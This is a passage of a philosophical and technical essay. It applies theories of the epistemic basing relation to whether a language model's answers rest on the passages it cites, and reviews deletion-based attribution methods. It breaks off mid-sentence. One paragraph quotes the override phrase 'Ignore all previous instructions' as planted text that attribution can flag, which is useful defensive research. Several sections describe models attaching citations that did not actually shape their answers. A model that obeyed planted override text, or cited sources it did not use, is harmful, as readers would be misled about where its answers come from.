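The most discussed objection to McCain concerns ordinary reasoning in several steps. Suppose Sally believes that it is Monday and that the library closes on Mondays, and infers that the library is closed. She also believes that she can't return her book if the library is closed, and infers that she can't return it. Her belief that it is Monday affects this final conclusion only through her belief that the library is closed, so it isn't a direct cause of the conclusion. On McCain's account, the conclusion therefore doesn't rest on her belief that it is Monday. This makes basing non-transitive, meaning that *A* can rest on *B*, and *B* on *C*, without *A* resting on *C*.

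McCain replies that Sally's final conclusion still depends on its being Monday. The conclusion is justified only if her belief that the library is closed is justified, and that belief rests on its being Monday. This is all a theory of justification needs. But Sally would naturally give "It's Monday" as one of her reasons for thinking she can't return the book, and on McCain's account she would be wrong. He can't easily relax the requirement of directness, because he needs it to exclude Sylvia's case.

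### Turri's cognitive traits

Turri allows the chain to have any number of links and asks what the causal process as a whole reveals about the person. He begins with a distinction that people recognise outside philosophy, between an outcome that *manifests* a disposition and one that merely happens because of it. If a baby knocks a glass to the floor and it breaks, the breaking manifests the glass's fragility. If someone catches a falling carafe because he knows glass is fragile, the carafe stays whole because of its fragility, but its staying whole doesn't manifest that fragility. Similarly, a microwave oven may boil a cup of water in the usual way, or its wiring may catch fire and the fire may boil the water. The boiling manifests the oven's power to boil water only in the first case.

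On Turri's account, a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason's causing the belief manifests at least some of the believer's cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or sustaining beliefs in certain circumstances. Examples include taking experience at face value, trusting what others say and drawing simple logical inferences. Bad habits, such as fallacious reasoning, also count, so a belief can be based on a bad reason. Some traits are hard to put into words, such as a shepherd's habit of expecting a storm when the sky looks a certain way.

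Part of Al's causal chain does manifest a trait, since he is disposed to believe that he is in pain when he is. Turri replies that one such link isn't enough. A baseball star's brilliant catch might inspire a fan to train for years and eventually make a brilliant catch himself, but the fan's catch wouldn't manifest the star's athleticism. The whole relation between seeing Sylvia and believing that his leg hurts has to manifest a trait, and Al has no habit of mind connecting the two. Turri's account also excludes Wilt's belief about the Patriots, because a random fault is not a trait.

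Critics of Turri's account ask which traits count. Ye designed Late and Running as a counterexample, since Joe has a standing disposition to believe that he is running when he believes that he is late. In Jewell's counterexample, Patrick tends to think badly of everything when he is distraught, and his distress now makes him believe that it isn't worth getting out of bed. This belief manifests a habit of forming beliefs in certain circumstances, but Patrick may hold it for no reason at all. A narrower definition might count only traits that normally lead to knowledge when the resulting belief is true, but Jewell points out that this would make it impossible to hold a belief only for bad reasons.

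Turri could say that Joe's disposition isn't a cognitive one, because it works through his legs. Ye answers that ordinary inference also works through something physical, the brain. The comparison isn't entirely convincing, since brain activity is part of how Joe thinks and running is not. But Turri would need Korcz's distinction between what is inside and outside the mind to rely on that difference.

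Turri's own description of Al contains a better reply. He says Al isn't disposed to *trust* that Sylvia's presence indicates that he is in pain. Joe likewise isn't disposed to trust that being late indicates that he is running. On this reading, the relevant trait is a disposition to treat one thing as a sign of another.

### Dispositions to treat something as a reason

Blake-Turner describes a family of theories that use a disposition of this kind. On these theories, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it in a way that manifests the person's disposition to treat the reason as a good one. Someone with this disposition will tend to mention the reason when asked why she holds the belief, and to give up the belief if she learns that the reason is false or doesn't support it. If Al learned that the woman was a stranger, not Sylvia, he would still believe that his leg hurt, and he wouldn't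 mention Sylvia as evidence that it did.

But a disposition can itself bring about its usual result in a deviant way. Blake-Turner illustrates this with an example from Ernest Sosa. A demon who hates it when fragile things hit hard surfaces destroys a fragile vase with a ray at the moment it hits the floor. The vase shatters when dropped, and does so because it is fragile, but the shattering doesn't manifest its fragility. To distinguish this case from an ordinary breakage, we seem to need an account of the right kind of causing, which the appeal to dispositions was supposed to supply.

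Turri answers that people understand manifestation well enough to sort such cases without a definition. Blake-Turner adds that manifestation is much broader than basing, so treating basing as an instance of it is some progress. This reply explains how basing resembles other things, but it helps little with a case like Patrick's, where people disagree about whether the relevant disposition has been manifested.

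Blake-Turner also wonders whether a reason has to cause a belief if manifesting a disposition is enough to pick it out as the reason on which the belief rests. On one dispositional theory, people base a belief on the reasons whose loss would make them revise it. This theory has no causal condition, so it doesn't need to rule out deviant causal chains. It gives the right answer about Al but the wrong one when someone has two reasons that are each sufficient.

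In *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, Vahid argues against existing attempts to use dispositions to exclude deviant causal chains, but proposes a different dispositional account. It starts from the difference between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief on the basis of those reasons, explains both in terms of dispositions, and derives an account of basing from that explanation.

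### Ye's cause of the causing

Ye thinks that all these attempts go wrong by examining *how* the reason causes the belief rather than *why* it does. On Ye's account, a belief that *p* is based on a reason *R* if and only if *R* causes the belief and the person's believing that *R* supports *p* causes *R* to do so.

To explain how something can cause one thing to cause another, Ye borrows a distinction from Fred Dretske. When someone clicks a computer mouse and the cursor moves, the click is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the engineers' work in building the computer so that a click would move the cursor. In an inference, the reason triggers the conclusion, and the belief that the reason supports the conclusion is the structuring cause, which makes the person able to draw that conclusion from the reason. The distinction also explains why this belief is not another premise, since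 it has a different causal role from the reason and only the reason is part of the basis.

Al doesn't believe that seeing Sylvia supports the claim that his leg hurts, so his belief about his leg isn't based on seeing her. Joe doesn't take being late as evidence that he is running, either. Once Sally has seen how the steps fit together, she does take the fact that it is Monday to support her conclusion about the book, so Ye can count that fact as a basis for her conclusion, but McCain can't.

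Like the doxastic theories, Ye's account may ask too much of small children and others who don't reflect on their evidence. A two-year-old who sees a tree and believes there is one has presumably never considered whether visual experience supports beliefs about trees. Ye replies that the required belief needn't be conscious or in words, and that thinking "if this, then that" may be enough. Some children will lack even this, and Ye accepts that it's less obvious their beliefs are based on their experience. If experience merely causes the child's belief, Ye asks, how does the child differ from Joe, whose belief also has a reliable cause? One could answer that the child's belief comes directly from seeing the tree, while Joe's comes by way of his legs. But Ye could fairly reply that this again relies on a difference between the causal paths, and that no one has yet said which paths are the right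 ones.

It is also unclear whether Ye's condition excludes every deviant chain. Ye gives a counterexample to the simpler view that a reason and a belief about its support need only jointly cause the conclusion. Someone thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that he is perspiring. The two thoughts excite him, the excitement makes him perspire, and he notices it. Both thoughts helped cause his belief that he is perspiring, but the belief isn't based on the heat of the room. Ye's own account excludes this case only if the thought about support didn't enable the thought about heat to have its effect. But suppose the thought about heat excited him only because he took the heat to show that he was perspiring. Then his thought about support seems to explain why the thought about heat caused the conclusion, even though the chain is still deviant.

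Jewell makes a similar point about theories that combine causes with beliefs about support. In Jewell's example, John has a brain lesion. Whenever he believes that someone is rude and that her rudeness makes it likely that she is his friend, the lesion makes those two beliefs produce and sustain a belief that she is his friend. John does no reasoning, and Jewell concludes that her rudeness is not the reason for which he believes she is his friend. Ye could require the belief about support to contribute to the new belief in a non-deviant way, but would then have to say what that way is.

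### Whether any definition will succeed

Jewell's own proposal is that believing for a reason is exercising a capacity to sustain one belief with another, where the function of the capacity is to be sensitive to good reasons. The capacity can work badly, so someone can still believe something for a bad reason, but a lesion like John's bypasses it altogether. Jewell argues that a capacity can have both a biological and a cognitive function, in answer to the possible objection that evolution shaped human thinking for survival and not for sensitivity to evidence. It is harder to distinguish using the capacity badly from bypassing it, but without that distinction the proposal only restates the problem of deviant causal chains.

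Davidson eventually stopped looking for a definition. In a later essay, "Intending", he recalled that he had once expected to describe the right way of causing an action without circularity. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's pessimism about action. Keil argues that it doesn't help to say that the causes must operate "normally" and leave scientists to work out what that means. The climber's nervousness breaks no law of nature, and nothing about the physical events by themselves marks them as deviant. Keil compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effects only in being unwanted. Comparing events with the agent's plan doesn't determine which chains are deviant either, since plans leave out most details and almost everything people do departs from them slightly.

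Brain lesions are a possible exception, because doctors can identify damage without first deciding which beliefs are based on which reasons. But nothing was wrong with Al's brain, so even a complete account of damage would not explain his case.

A philosopher can give up on a definition and still claim that reasons are causes. Davidson still held that the freedom to act is a causal power, although he thought nobody could fully state its causal conditions. Turri similarly observes that murder requires causing a death in the right way, and that seeing an object requires the object to cause one's experience in the right way. Philosophers can't say exactly what "the right way" is, but few people therefore doubt that murder and sight involve causes. On this view, it can be clear that Al's belief rests on his pain and not on seeing Sylvia, even if no general formula separates the bases of beliefs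 from their other causes.

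## What these theories would require of a language model

Theories of basing are about people, who have beliefs and reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have either. If they have neither, one might conclude that their answers are never based on the passages they cite and that there is nothing to test.

### Objections to giving models reasons

One objection comes from the debate about explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the outputs of systems too complex for people to follow. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, considers two families of views about explaining a decision by someone's reasons. On causal and dispositional views, people's reasons involve a normative attitude, roughly taking something to count in favour of what they do. Graff finds it unclear how an opaque model's states could produce that attitude. On interpretative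 views, a reason explanation shows what was good about the decision from the decision-maker's own perspective. This assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, which Graff argues opaque models lack.

Graff recommends treating these explanations as causal instead, and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely too heavily on a system. Testing citations is still worthwhile on this view. If a researcher shows that the content of the sentence about Berlin caused the answer "Berlin", that causal explanation covers most of what someone following the citation wants to know, although Graff would deny that the sentence was the model's *reason*.

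Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, makes an argument about people that seems to apply to models too. A reason is about something and has a logical relation to the belief it supports, but the flow of sodium ions into a neuron has neither property. People can usually call their reasons to mind and revise them, which they can't do with their neurons. Moore also compares ordinary brain processes to tumours, tarot cards and coin tosses, which can cause beliefs without being reasons for them. A model's computations are long series of multiplications and additions, which look no more like reasons than the flow of ions does.

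However, Moore only denies that a brain process *as such* can be the basis of a belief. Moore accepts that the brain may realise a person's reasons, and that a reason may cause a belief through neural events. Similarly, what the passage says is a ground for thinking that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and certain units in a network may carry that information, but the fact that those units were active is not itself a ground. So researchers who find the components that produced an answer still have to find out what those components represented. Moore's points about access and revision are harder to answer, because Moore counts unconscious reasons as bases only because people could become aware of them, and it is unclear whether a model can do anything comparable.

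Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, concludes from two experiments that the outputs of language models "systematically lack proper basing relations". In one, a model tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine code. In the other, it adjusted 24 settings that control how a neural network trains. In the compiler task, 72% of the model's choices improved the result, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements that followed. In the training task, the figures were 60% and 90%.

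In one compiler example, the model recommended a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor doesn't find the data it needs in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed close to 22.2%. In the training task, the model correctly attributed instability to a change of training method, but its fix failed, and the network's error score on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

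Despite both mismatches, the model may have based its choices on its explanations. It may have chosen the compiler instruction because of the mistaken idea about cache misses and succeeded by luck. Sam's belief about the rain rested on her horoscope, even though horoscopes don't predict the weather. A correct explanation can also lead to a choice that fails, as when a doctor prescribes a drug because of a correct diagnosis and the drug doesn't work. To learn whether the explanations guided the choices, someone would have to change an explanation, or the measurements behind it, and see whether the choice changed too. Chacón Sartori's experiments compare explanations with results but don't include this step.

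Chacón Sartori also found that performance got worse as feedback accumulated, and argues that it should have improved if the outputs were based on the evidence. But if feedback makes a model's choices worse, it is evidently influencing them, which suggests that the model uses the evidence badly rather than not at all. Chacón Sartori accepts that testing one type of model on two tasks can show only that such mismatches are possible, not how common they are. These results are therefore too limited to support a claim about what models systematically lack.

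### Reasons without beliefs

Graff's targets include *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022). They imagine Herbert, a manager whose hiring software ranks an applicant called April lower than he does. Unless he learns what information the ranking relied on, he has no sensible way to decide whether he or the software is right. They call this information the system's motivating reasons. They define a motivating reason functionally, as information that plays a certain role in determining the output, and the system needn't be aware of it. A motivating reason can be a bad one, as when an image classifier labels a picture "wolf" because there is snow in it.

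The definition leaves out the attitude Graff requires, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks this attitude is what makes something a reason. It also doesn't say which role the information has to play. Seeing Sylvia, for example, played a role in determining Al's belief that his leg hurt. One of Baum and colleagues' own examples shows why the role matters. April's mother has bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert learns that the software would have recommended April without the bribe. He still can't tell whether the software counted the bribe against her or merely stopped counting her Yale degree in her favour.

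Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for something like belief inside the model. Sceptics say that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected human beings for reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things, and a model might similarly keep track of which sentences are true because this helps it to predict text. On their proposal, an internal representation of truth is belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards:

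- *accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs;
- *coherence*: it is roughly consistent, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it;
- *uniformity*: it takes the same form across different subjects;
- *use*: the model relies on it to produce its output.

The evidence that models meet these standards is mixed. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a method for telling from a model's internal states whether it treats a sentence as true. On a set of common facts, the method's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Even a model that met all four standards would have only something like the belief that Berlin is the capital, because the standards don't cover what that belief is based on.

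Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, apply the word "reason" to single units in a network. They measure how strongly a unit's activity favours a proposition by

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{odds of the proposition after taking the unit into account}}{\text{odds of the proposition before}}$$

In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, a unit might support "this is a 3" with a strength of 2.36, which means it multiplies the odds of that answer by about 112. Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the measure by showing the network images of a digit while drastically altering the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit. For nine of the ten digits, the network's answer always changed. Their work shows that researchers can define reasons for a network and test them by intervention, but these reasons are the activities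 of units rather than passages of text that a model could cite.

Basing can also be defined for models without referring to belief. In an adapted version of the dispositional theory that Bondy describes, an answer is based on a passage, roughly, if the model is disposed to change or withdraw the answer if the passage is removed. Researchers can test this whether or not they think models have minds. The adapted theory has the same trouble as the original when two causes are each sufficient for the answer, but the other theories can also be adapted to avoid referring to belief.

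Titus and Carter would say that a functional definition leaves out something essential. In their view, people who base a belief on reasons must be sensitive, from their own point of view, to how the contents of those reasons bear on the belief. If so, a model could meet every functional condition without believing anything for a reason. But a functional definition would still distinguish between a model that took "Berlin" from the passage and one that remembered it, which is the difference that matters for citations.

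### Four conditions

The theories of basing, read functionally, suggest four conditions for saying that a model's answer is based on a passage. The list combines ideas from several philosophers, none of whom proposed it as a test for language models.

- *Dependence*: the answer changes with the evidence when the tester holds off other causes that would be sufficient for the same answer.
- *Content*: what the passage says makes the difference, not its presence, position or wording.
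- *Route*: the passage's influence runs through an internal representation of what it says.
- *Generality*: the same dependence recurs across other questions and passages.

The requirement that an answer depend on the cited evidence comes from McCain's account of causes. A model may be able to answer "Berlin" from its parametric memory alone, or from a second passage that names the city. Removing one passage may then change nothing, just as the woman whose neighbours are away keeps her belief when she loses one of her two reasons. McCain's imaginary experimenter can switch off the other causes first, but it is hard to delete a single fact from a network and leave everything else intact. Testers therefore have to get around the model's memory, for example by asking about things it can't have learned in training.

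The Content condition comes from an objection that Titus and Carter raise against McCain. On his account, the contents of a person's reasons must support the belief, but they needn't play any particular part in causing it. Titus and Carter point out that wanting something to be true is occasionally good evidence that it is. For example, someone who wants to finish a marathon is more likely to finish it. But she may believe that she will finish merely because she wants to, without seeing her desire as evidence. Moore favours a similar requirement, that a reason must cause a belief because of the logical relation between them. Al's belief doesn't meet this requirement, since he formed it because seeing Sylvia rattled him, not because seeing her supported it.

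For a model, let $d$ be the text of a passage, $c(d)$ the answer that the passage gives to the question, and $f(d)$ the answer that the model gives when its memory is out of play. Dependence requires only that some change to $d$ changes $f(d)$. A model that met the Content condition perfectly would satisfy

$$f(d) = c(d)$$

for every passage $d$ that answers the question. It would say "Berlin" if the passage read "Germany's capital city is Berlin" and "Bonn" if it read "The capital of Germany is Bonn".

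A model could pass both of these tests and still have answered a particular question from memory. Suppose it reads the capital from a passage only when it can't recall the answer. It will follow the passage perfectly in any test that prevents it from using its memory. But when its memory is available, the passage is only a backup, like the person who would have switched on the lamp if the timer had failed. Dependence and Content therefore establish what a model can do with a passage, while Route concerns how it produced a particular answer.

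Korcz's requirement that the causal chain stay inside the mind can't be applied unchanged to a language model, because everything between the prompt and the answer happens inside the network. The Route condition instead requires the chain to include a representation of what the passage says. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for when a pattern of activity represents a property of the text. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. In the Berlin example, the representation would be an internal state that varies with the city named as the capital, affects the answer, and would be wrong if the model misread the sentence.

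Calculations between such states don't break the causal chain, just as firing neurons don't stop a person from making an inference. But like Korcz's requirement, the condition doesn't exclude faulty causal chains that are entirely internal. Wilt's belief about the lettuce caused his belief about football through a chain that stayed within his mind, and a representation of the right content might affect a model's answer in a similarly irrelevant way.

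The Generality condition adapts Turri's idea that basing manifests a stable trait of the believer. Wilt's fault was random, and changing one passage might likewise alter one answer through some accident of the prompt. If the same kind of change has the same effect for a hundred countries, an accident is much less likely. Testers still have to decide which cases to include, since a model that reliably takes capitals from passages may not do the same with drug doses. Regularity also isn't enough without the other conditions. Joe regularly comes to believe he is running when he believes he is late, but being late is not his reason for believing he is running.

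Ye's theory would add the stronger requirement that the reason causes the belief *because* the person believes that the reason supports it. Ye imagines someone who believes that all humans are mortal but doesn't see what this has to do with her own mortality. If a glitch in her brain then makes the first belief cause the belief that she is mortal, she hasn't based the second belief on the first. A model would likewise need an internal representation of the passage as *supporting* the answer, and the passage would have to influence the answer because of that representation. If a model met this requirement and a tester could switch off that representation alone, the model would still represent what the passage says, but the passage would no longer influence the answer.

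It is hard to say what would count as such a representation. Ye argues that the required state is a belief about support, not merely a disposition to draw the conclusion. Training might seem to be the structuring cause of a passage's influence, in Dretske's sense, like the engineers' work in the example of the mouse and cursor. On Ye's view, however, it would not be enough for training to give a model a disposition to use relevant passages. The representation could form late, because Ye requires the belief only before the causal chain is complete, which for a model would mean before it writes the answer. A model could meet the other four conditions without meeting this one, and critics of Ye would say the same of small children.

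### Three deviant cases

The following invented cases show how a passage could cause a model's answer without being its basis. In each, the model is asked for the capital of Germany and given passage 1, which contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin, which is also the country's largest city." The model replies "Berlin [1]".

In the first case, the passage only triggers recall. A small model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but it answers "Munich" when it gets the question alone. The words "The capital of Germany is" match the wording from training and trigger recall of the stored answer. The model doesn't use the rest of the sentence. Similarly, Adede's remark made So-Hyun look at the dog and remember the breed. The case violates Route because the passage influences the answer through a stored fact, not through a representation of the passage's content.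 It also violates Content because the model would have answered "Berlin" even if the passage had had "Bonn" in place of "Berlin".

In the second case, the model answers instead of abstaining simply because a passage is present. Its developers have instructed it to reply "I don't know" if the search finds nothing. The model has memorized that Berlin is the capital, and it says so once the prompt contains any passage, even an article about growing tulips. This violates Content, and therefore Route as well, because what the passage says has no influence on the answer. Repeating the test with other questions wouldn't reveal the problem if the model had memorized those answers too, because the same pattern would appear each time.

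The third model has no memory of Germany's capital and misreads the passage, because it looks for the largest city whenever it is asked for a capital. This gives the right answer for Germany, but if a passage said that Canberra is the capital of Australia and Sydney its largest city, the model would answer "Sydney". The case violates Generality because the model doesn't give the stated capital for every country. It also violates Content, but a careless test would miss this. If a tester replaced "Berlin" with "Bonn" in passage 1, the model would answer "Bonn", as if it had read the sentence correctly.

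All three citations are faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, because each time the passage was in the prompt, supported the answer and had a causal effect on it. Removing the passage would also change the answer each time. Asking about a country the model had never read about would expose the first two failures, because the model would have no stored answer to recall. It would expose the third only if the country's capital was not its largest city.

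## Removing the evidence and measuring the change

If a model took its answer from a passage, deleting the passage from the prompt should change the answer or make it less likely. Researchers call such a deletion an ablation. They can measure its effect by having the model answer again and comparing the two answers. They can also compare the original answer's probability with and without the passage in the prompt, which detects changes too small to alter the wording.

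### One passage at a time

Leave-one-out ablation deletes each passage in turn, putting it back before deleting the next. Let $C$ be the supplied passages, $s_i$ one of them, $Q$ the question and $R$ the answer. A common score for $s_i$ is the fall in the answer's log-probability:

$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p_{\text{LM}}(R \mid C, Q) - \log p_{\text{LM}}(R \mid C \setminus s_i, Q)$$

The method runs into trouble when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose passages 1 and 2 both state that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" with these probabilities:

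| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.98 |
| 1 only | 0.97 |
| 2 only | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Deleting either passage alone lowers the probability by 0.01, so leave-one-out makes both look irrelevant, but deleting both lowers it by 0.68. The same problem arises in the example of the woman whose neighbours were away, because she kept her belief when she lost just one of her two reasons.

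A tester can get a better measure of passage 1's effect by deleting passage 2 first. Deleting passage 1 then lowers the probability of "Berlin" from 0.97 to 0.30, a drop of 0.67. McCain's definition of an actual cause allows deleting passage 2 first because that barely changes the probability of "Berlin". Passage 1 therefore counts as an actual cause of the answer, and passage 2 does too by the same reasoning.

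McCain's further condition is harder to meet, because it requires the reasons to be enough by themselves when the experimenter sets every other direct cause to zero. The 0.97 doesn't show that passage 1 is enough by itself, because the tester has removed only passage 2 and the model still has its parametric memory. The 0.30 is how often memory, guesswork and hints in the question lead to "Berlin" without either passage. The real figure would probably be close to 1 for a fact as well known as this one, so deleting passages would hardly matter, but it should be close to zero for a fact that the model couldn't have learned in training.

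The model may rely on its memory more or less when it has the passages, so the 0.30 doesn't mean that memory produced 30% of the answers it gives with them. If the words of a passage trigger recall of something the model wouldn't otherwise have retrieved, part of the 0.67 is also due to memory.

Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players, take both kinds of comparison into account. Imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt one by one. A passage's Shapley value is the difference it makes on being added, averaged over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the passages in $S$, and there are $d$ passages in all, then

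$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{s_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{s_i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The example has only two possible orders. Passage 1 adds 0.67 if it goes in first and 0.01 if it goes in second, so its value is the average, 0.34. Passage 2 also gets 0.34, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.98.

Even with an equal split, the model may have used only one passage, with the other as a backup, like the missing car in the neighbours example.

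Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because each extra passage doubles the number of subsets. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets, and 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for retrieved documents and reports that this is feasible only for small numbers of them. It also notes that the calculation assumes independent documents, which is unrealistic when a search retrieved them all for the same question.

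### Random subsets and a linear model

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, estimates the effects of many sentences from a few deletions. For each trial, it keeps or deletes every sentence with equal probability. It records the choices as a list $v$ of ones (kept) and zeros (deleted) and calculates the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer from what is left. It then converts this to log-odds,

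$$g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$$

because probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while a sum of separate effects can take any value. Finally, it fits a linear model $\hat{g}(v) = b + \sum_i w_i v_i$ to the results by choosing the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(g(v_j) - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $n$ is the number of trials. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of sentence $i$. The last term, which makes this a LASSO regression, penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. It also explains why so few trials are needed: the number grows in proportion to the sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences, of which two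 were mainly responsible for the answer. Even so, scoring an answer costs about 32 times as much as writing it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked ContextCite's scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's log-probability fell. They also tested whether the scores predicted which of several new random deletions would lower it most. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on the model's attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Users can repeat the prediction check on a particular answer by setting aside a few trials.

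That check is worth making when sources overlap, because in a linear model a sentence adds the same amount whatever else is in the prompt. Fitting the linear model without the penalty to all four cases in the Berlin table gives each passage a weight of 2.37. The fitted model predicts that the language model will answer "Berlin" 53% of the time with neither passage, but the true figure is 30%.

A high score indicates influence of any kind, including influence from text that isn't evidence for the answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, which is useful for catching attacks. A sentence can also score low even though the answer ultimately depends on it. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows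 from the model's own previous sentence, which remains when the tester deletes the source.

### Rewarding citations that pass a removal test

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used deletions to improve citations. Let $r$ be a statement and $E$ the set of sentences that it cites. They define one score for whether the cited sentences are necessary and another for whether they are sufficient:

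$$\text{Prob-Drop} = \log p_{\text{LM}}(r \mid C) - \log p_{\text{LM}}(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{Prob-Hold} = \log p_{\text{LM}}(r \mid E) - \log p_{\text{LM}}(r \mid C)$$

The reward for a citation is their sum, in which the terms for the full context cancel:

$$\text{Reward} = \log p_{\text{LM}}(r \mid E) - \log p_{\text{LM}}(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

In the Berlin example, citing passage 1 alone gives a reward of log 0.97 − log 0.97 = 0, because the uncited copy supports the answer just as well. Citing both gives log 0.98 − log 0.30, or about 1.18. The reward is therefore higher for citing every copy of a fact, even though one would satisfy most readers. Citing one copy still gives a higher reward than citing an irrelevant third passage, which would give about −1.18.

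Chuang and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model propose ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the set with the highest reward. This raised the average citation F1, which combines recall and precision, from 73.8 to 77.5 on a benchmark of questions about long documents. Training the model on 2,000 examples with citations chosen this way, and then choosing among ten again, raised it to 79.1. To stop the model from learning simply to cite more, they added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs. Without that step, the average citation grew from 106 to 153 tokens, and F1 on one of the five tasks was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

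The reported gains are in these F1 scores, which depend on OpenAI's GPT-4o judging whether the cited text supports the statement. The reward instead measures whether the cited text influenced the statement. The procedure also chooses among citations without changing the statement. If the model wrote the statement from memory, all ten candidate citations may earn a reward near zero, and the procedure will still attach one of them.

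### How often facts have copies

Overlapping sources are common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long illustrated documents and found that 19.5% had a strict copy of a required fact outside the places the benchmark's annotators had marked. In one survey report, a chart on page 7 shows that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The same figure appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

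They then gave four models six-page inputs that contained such copies and covered the facts with grey boxes, or with a "masked" marker for a model that read only text. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers covered only the marked place but became wrong when they covered every known copy. For GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, 93.8% of correct answers stayed correct with the marked place covered, and 53.1% with every known copy covered. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues chose cases that had copies. Some answers stayed correct even with every known copy covered because the figure was still visible somewhere in an image.

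ContextCite divided the credit on these documents much as the linear model did in the Berlin example. A marked block of text with copies elsewhere scored about a third as much as a comparable block without copies, and all the copies together scored about as much as that single block.

Deleting one copy of a fact shows whether that copy was necessary for the answer, and deleting every copy shows whether the answer depended on the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither deletion identifies which copy the model read.

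### A perfect citation record with uncited influences

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, compared the documents that a model cited with those whose removal changed its output. They gave a model with three billion parameters ten retrieved documents per question. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which answers require facts from more than one document. Their ideal measure of a document's influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without it:

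$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid q, R)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid q, R \setminus \{r_i\})\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R$ the set of retrieved documents and $r_i$ the document removed. The divergence is zero if removing the document changes none of the probabilities, and positive otherwise. Their software didn't supply these probabilities, so they had the model answer again and used a substitute:

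$$\phi(r_i) = 0.8\,\Delta a + 0.2\,\Delta c$$

$\Delta a$ is one minus the share of words the two answers have in common, and $\Delta c$ is the same measure for the two sets of citations.

Faizan and Alharthi report a case in which the model was asked whether two film directors, Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark's annotators had marked as evidence. When Faizan and Alharthi removed the ten documents one at a time, only one of the two cited documents counted as influential, while seven of the eight uncited ones did.

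They tentatively suggest that documents about other American film-makers helped keep the answer stable. However, the numbers also fit a simpler explanation. The average influence score in this case was 0.97 out of 1, so even the least influential document must have scored at least about 0.65. Removing almost any document seems to have made the model write quite different text, and the score doesn't distinguish a new verdict from new wording. The cut-off for "influential" was normally the median score for the question, so the cited document was weakly influential only compared with the others.

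The score can also miss a real effect. If removing a document lowers the probability of a word from 0.9 to 0.6, the model may still write that word. Faizan and Alharthi left the removal test out of their main run of 7,405 questions because it needs 11 answers per question instead of one. Their case shows that a perfect citation record can occur alongside very different removal scores, but not how often this happens.

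### Fact-checking with the evidence removed in rounds

A task with fixed labels avoids the problem of changed wording. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and a document divided into numbered sentences. The models had to label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and list the sentences they relied on. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. The full document supported or refuted every claim, so a model that relied on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information" once it was gone.

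Let $a_0$ be the model's accuracy before any deletion and $a_r$ its accuracy after round $r$, still judged by the original label. The three measures are

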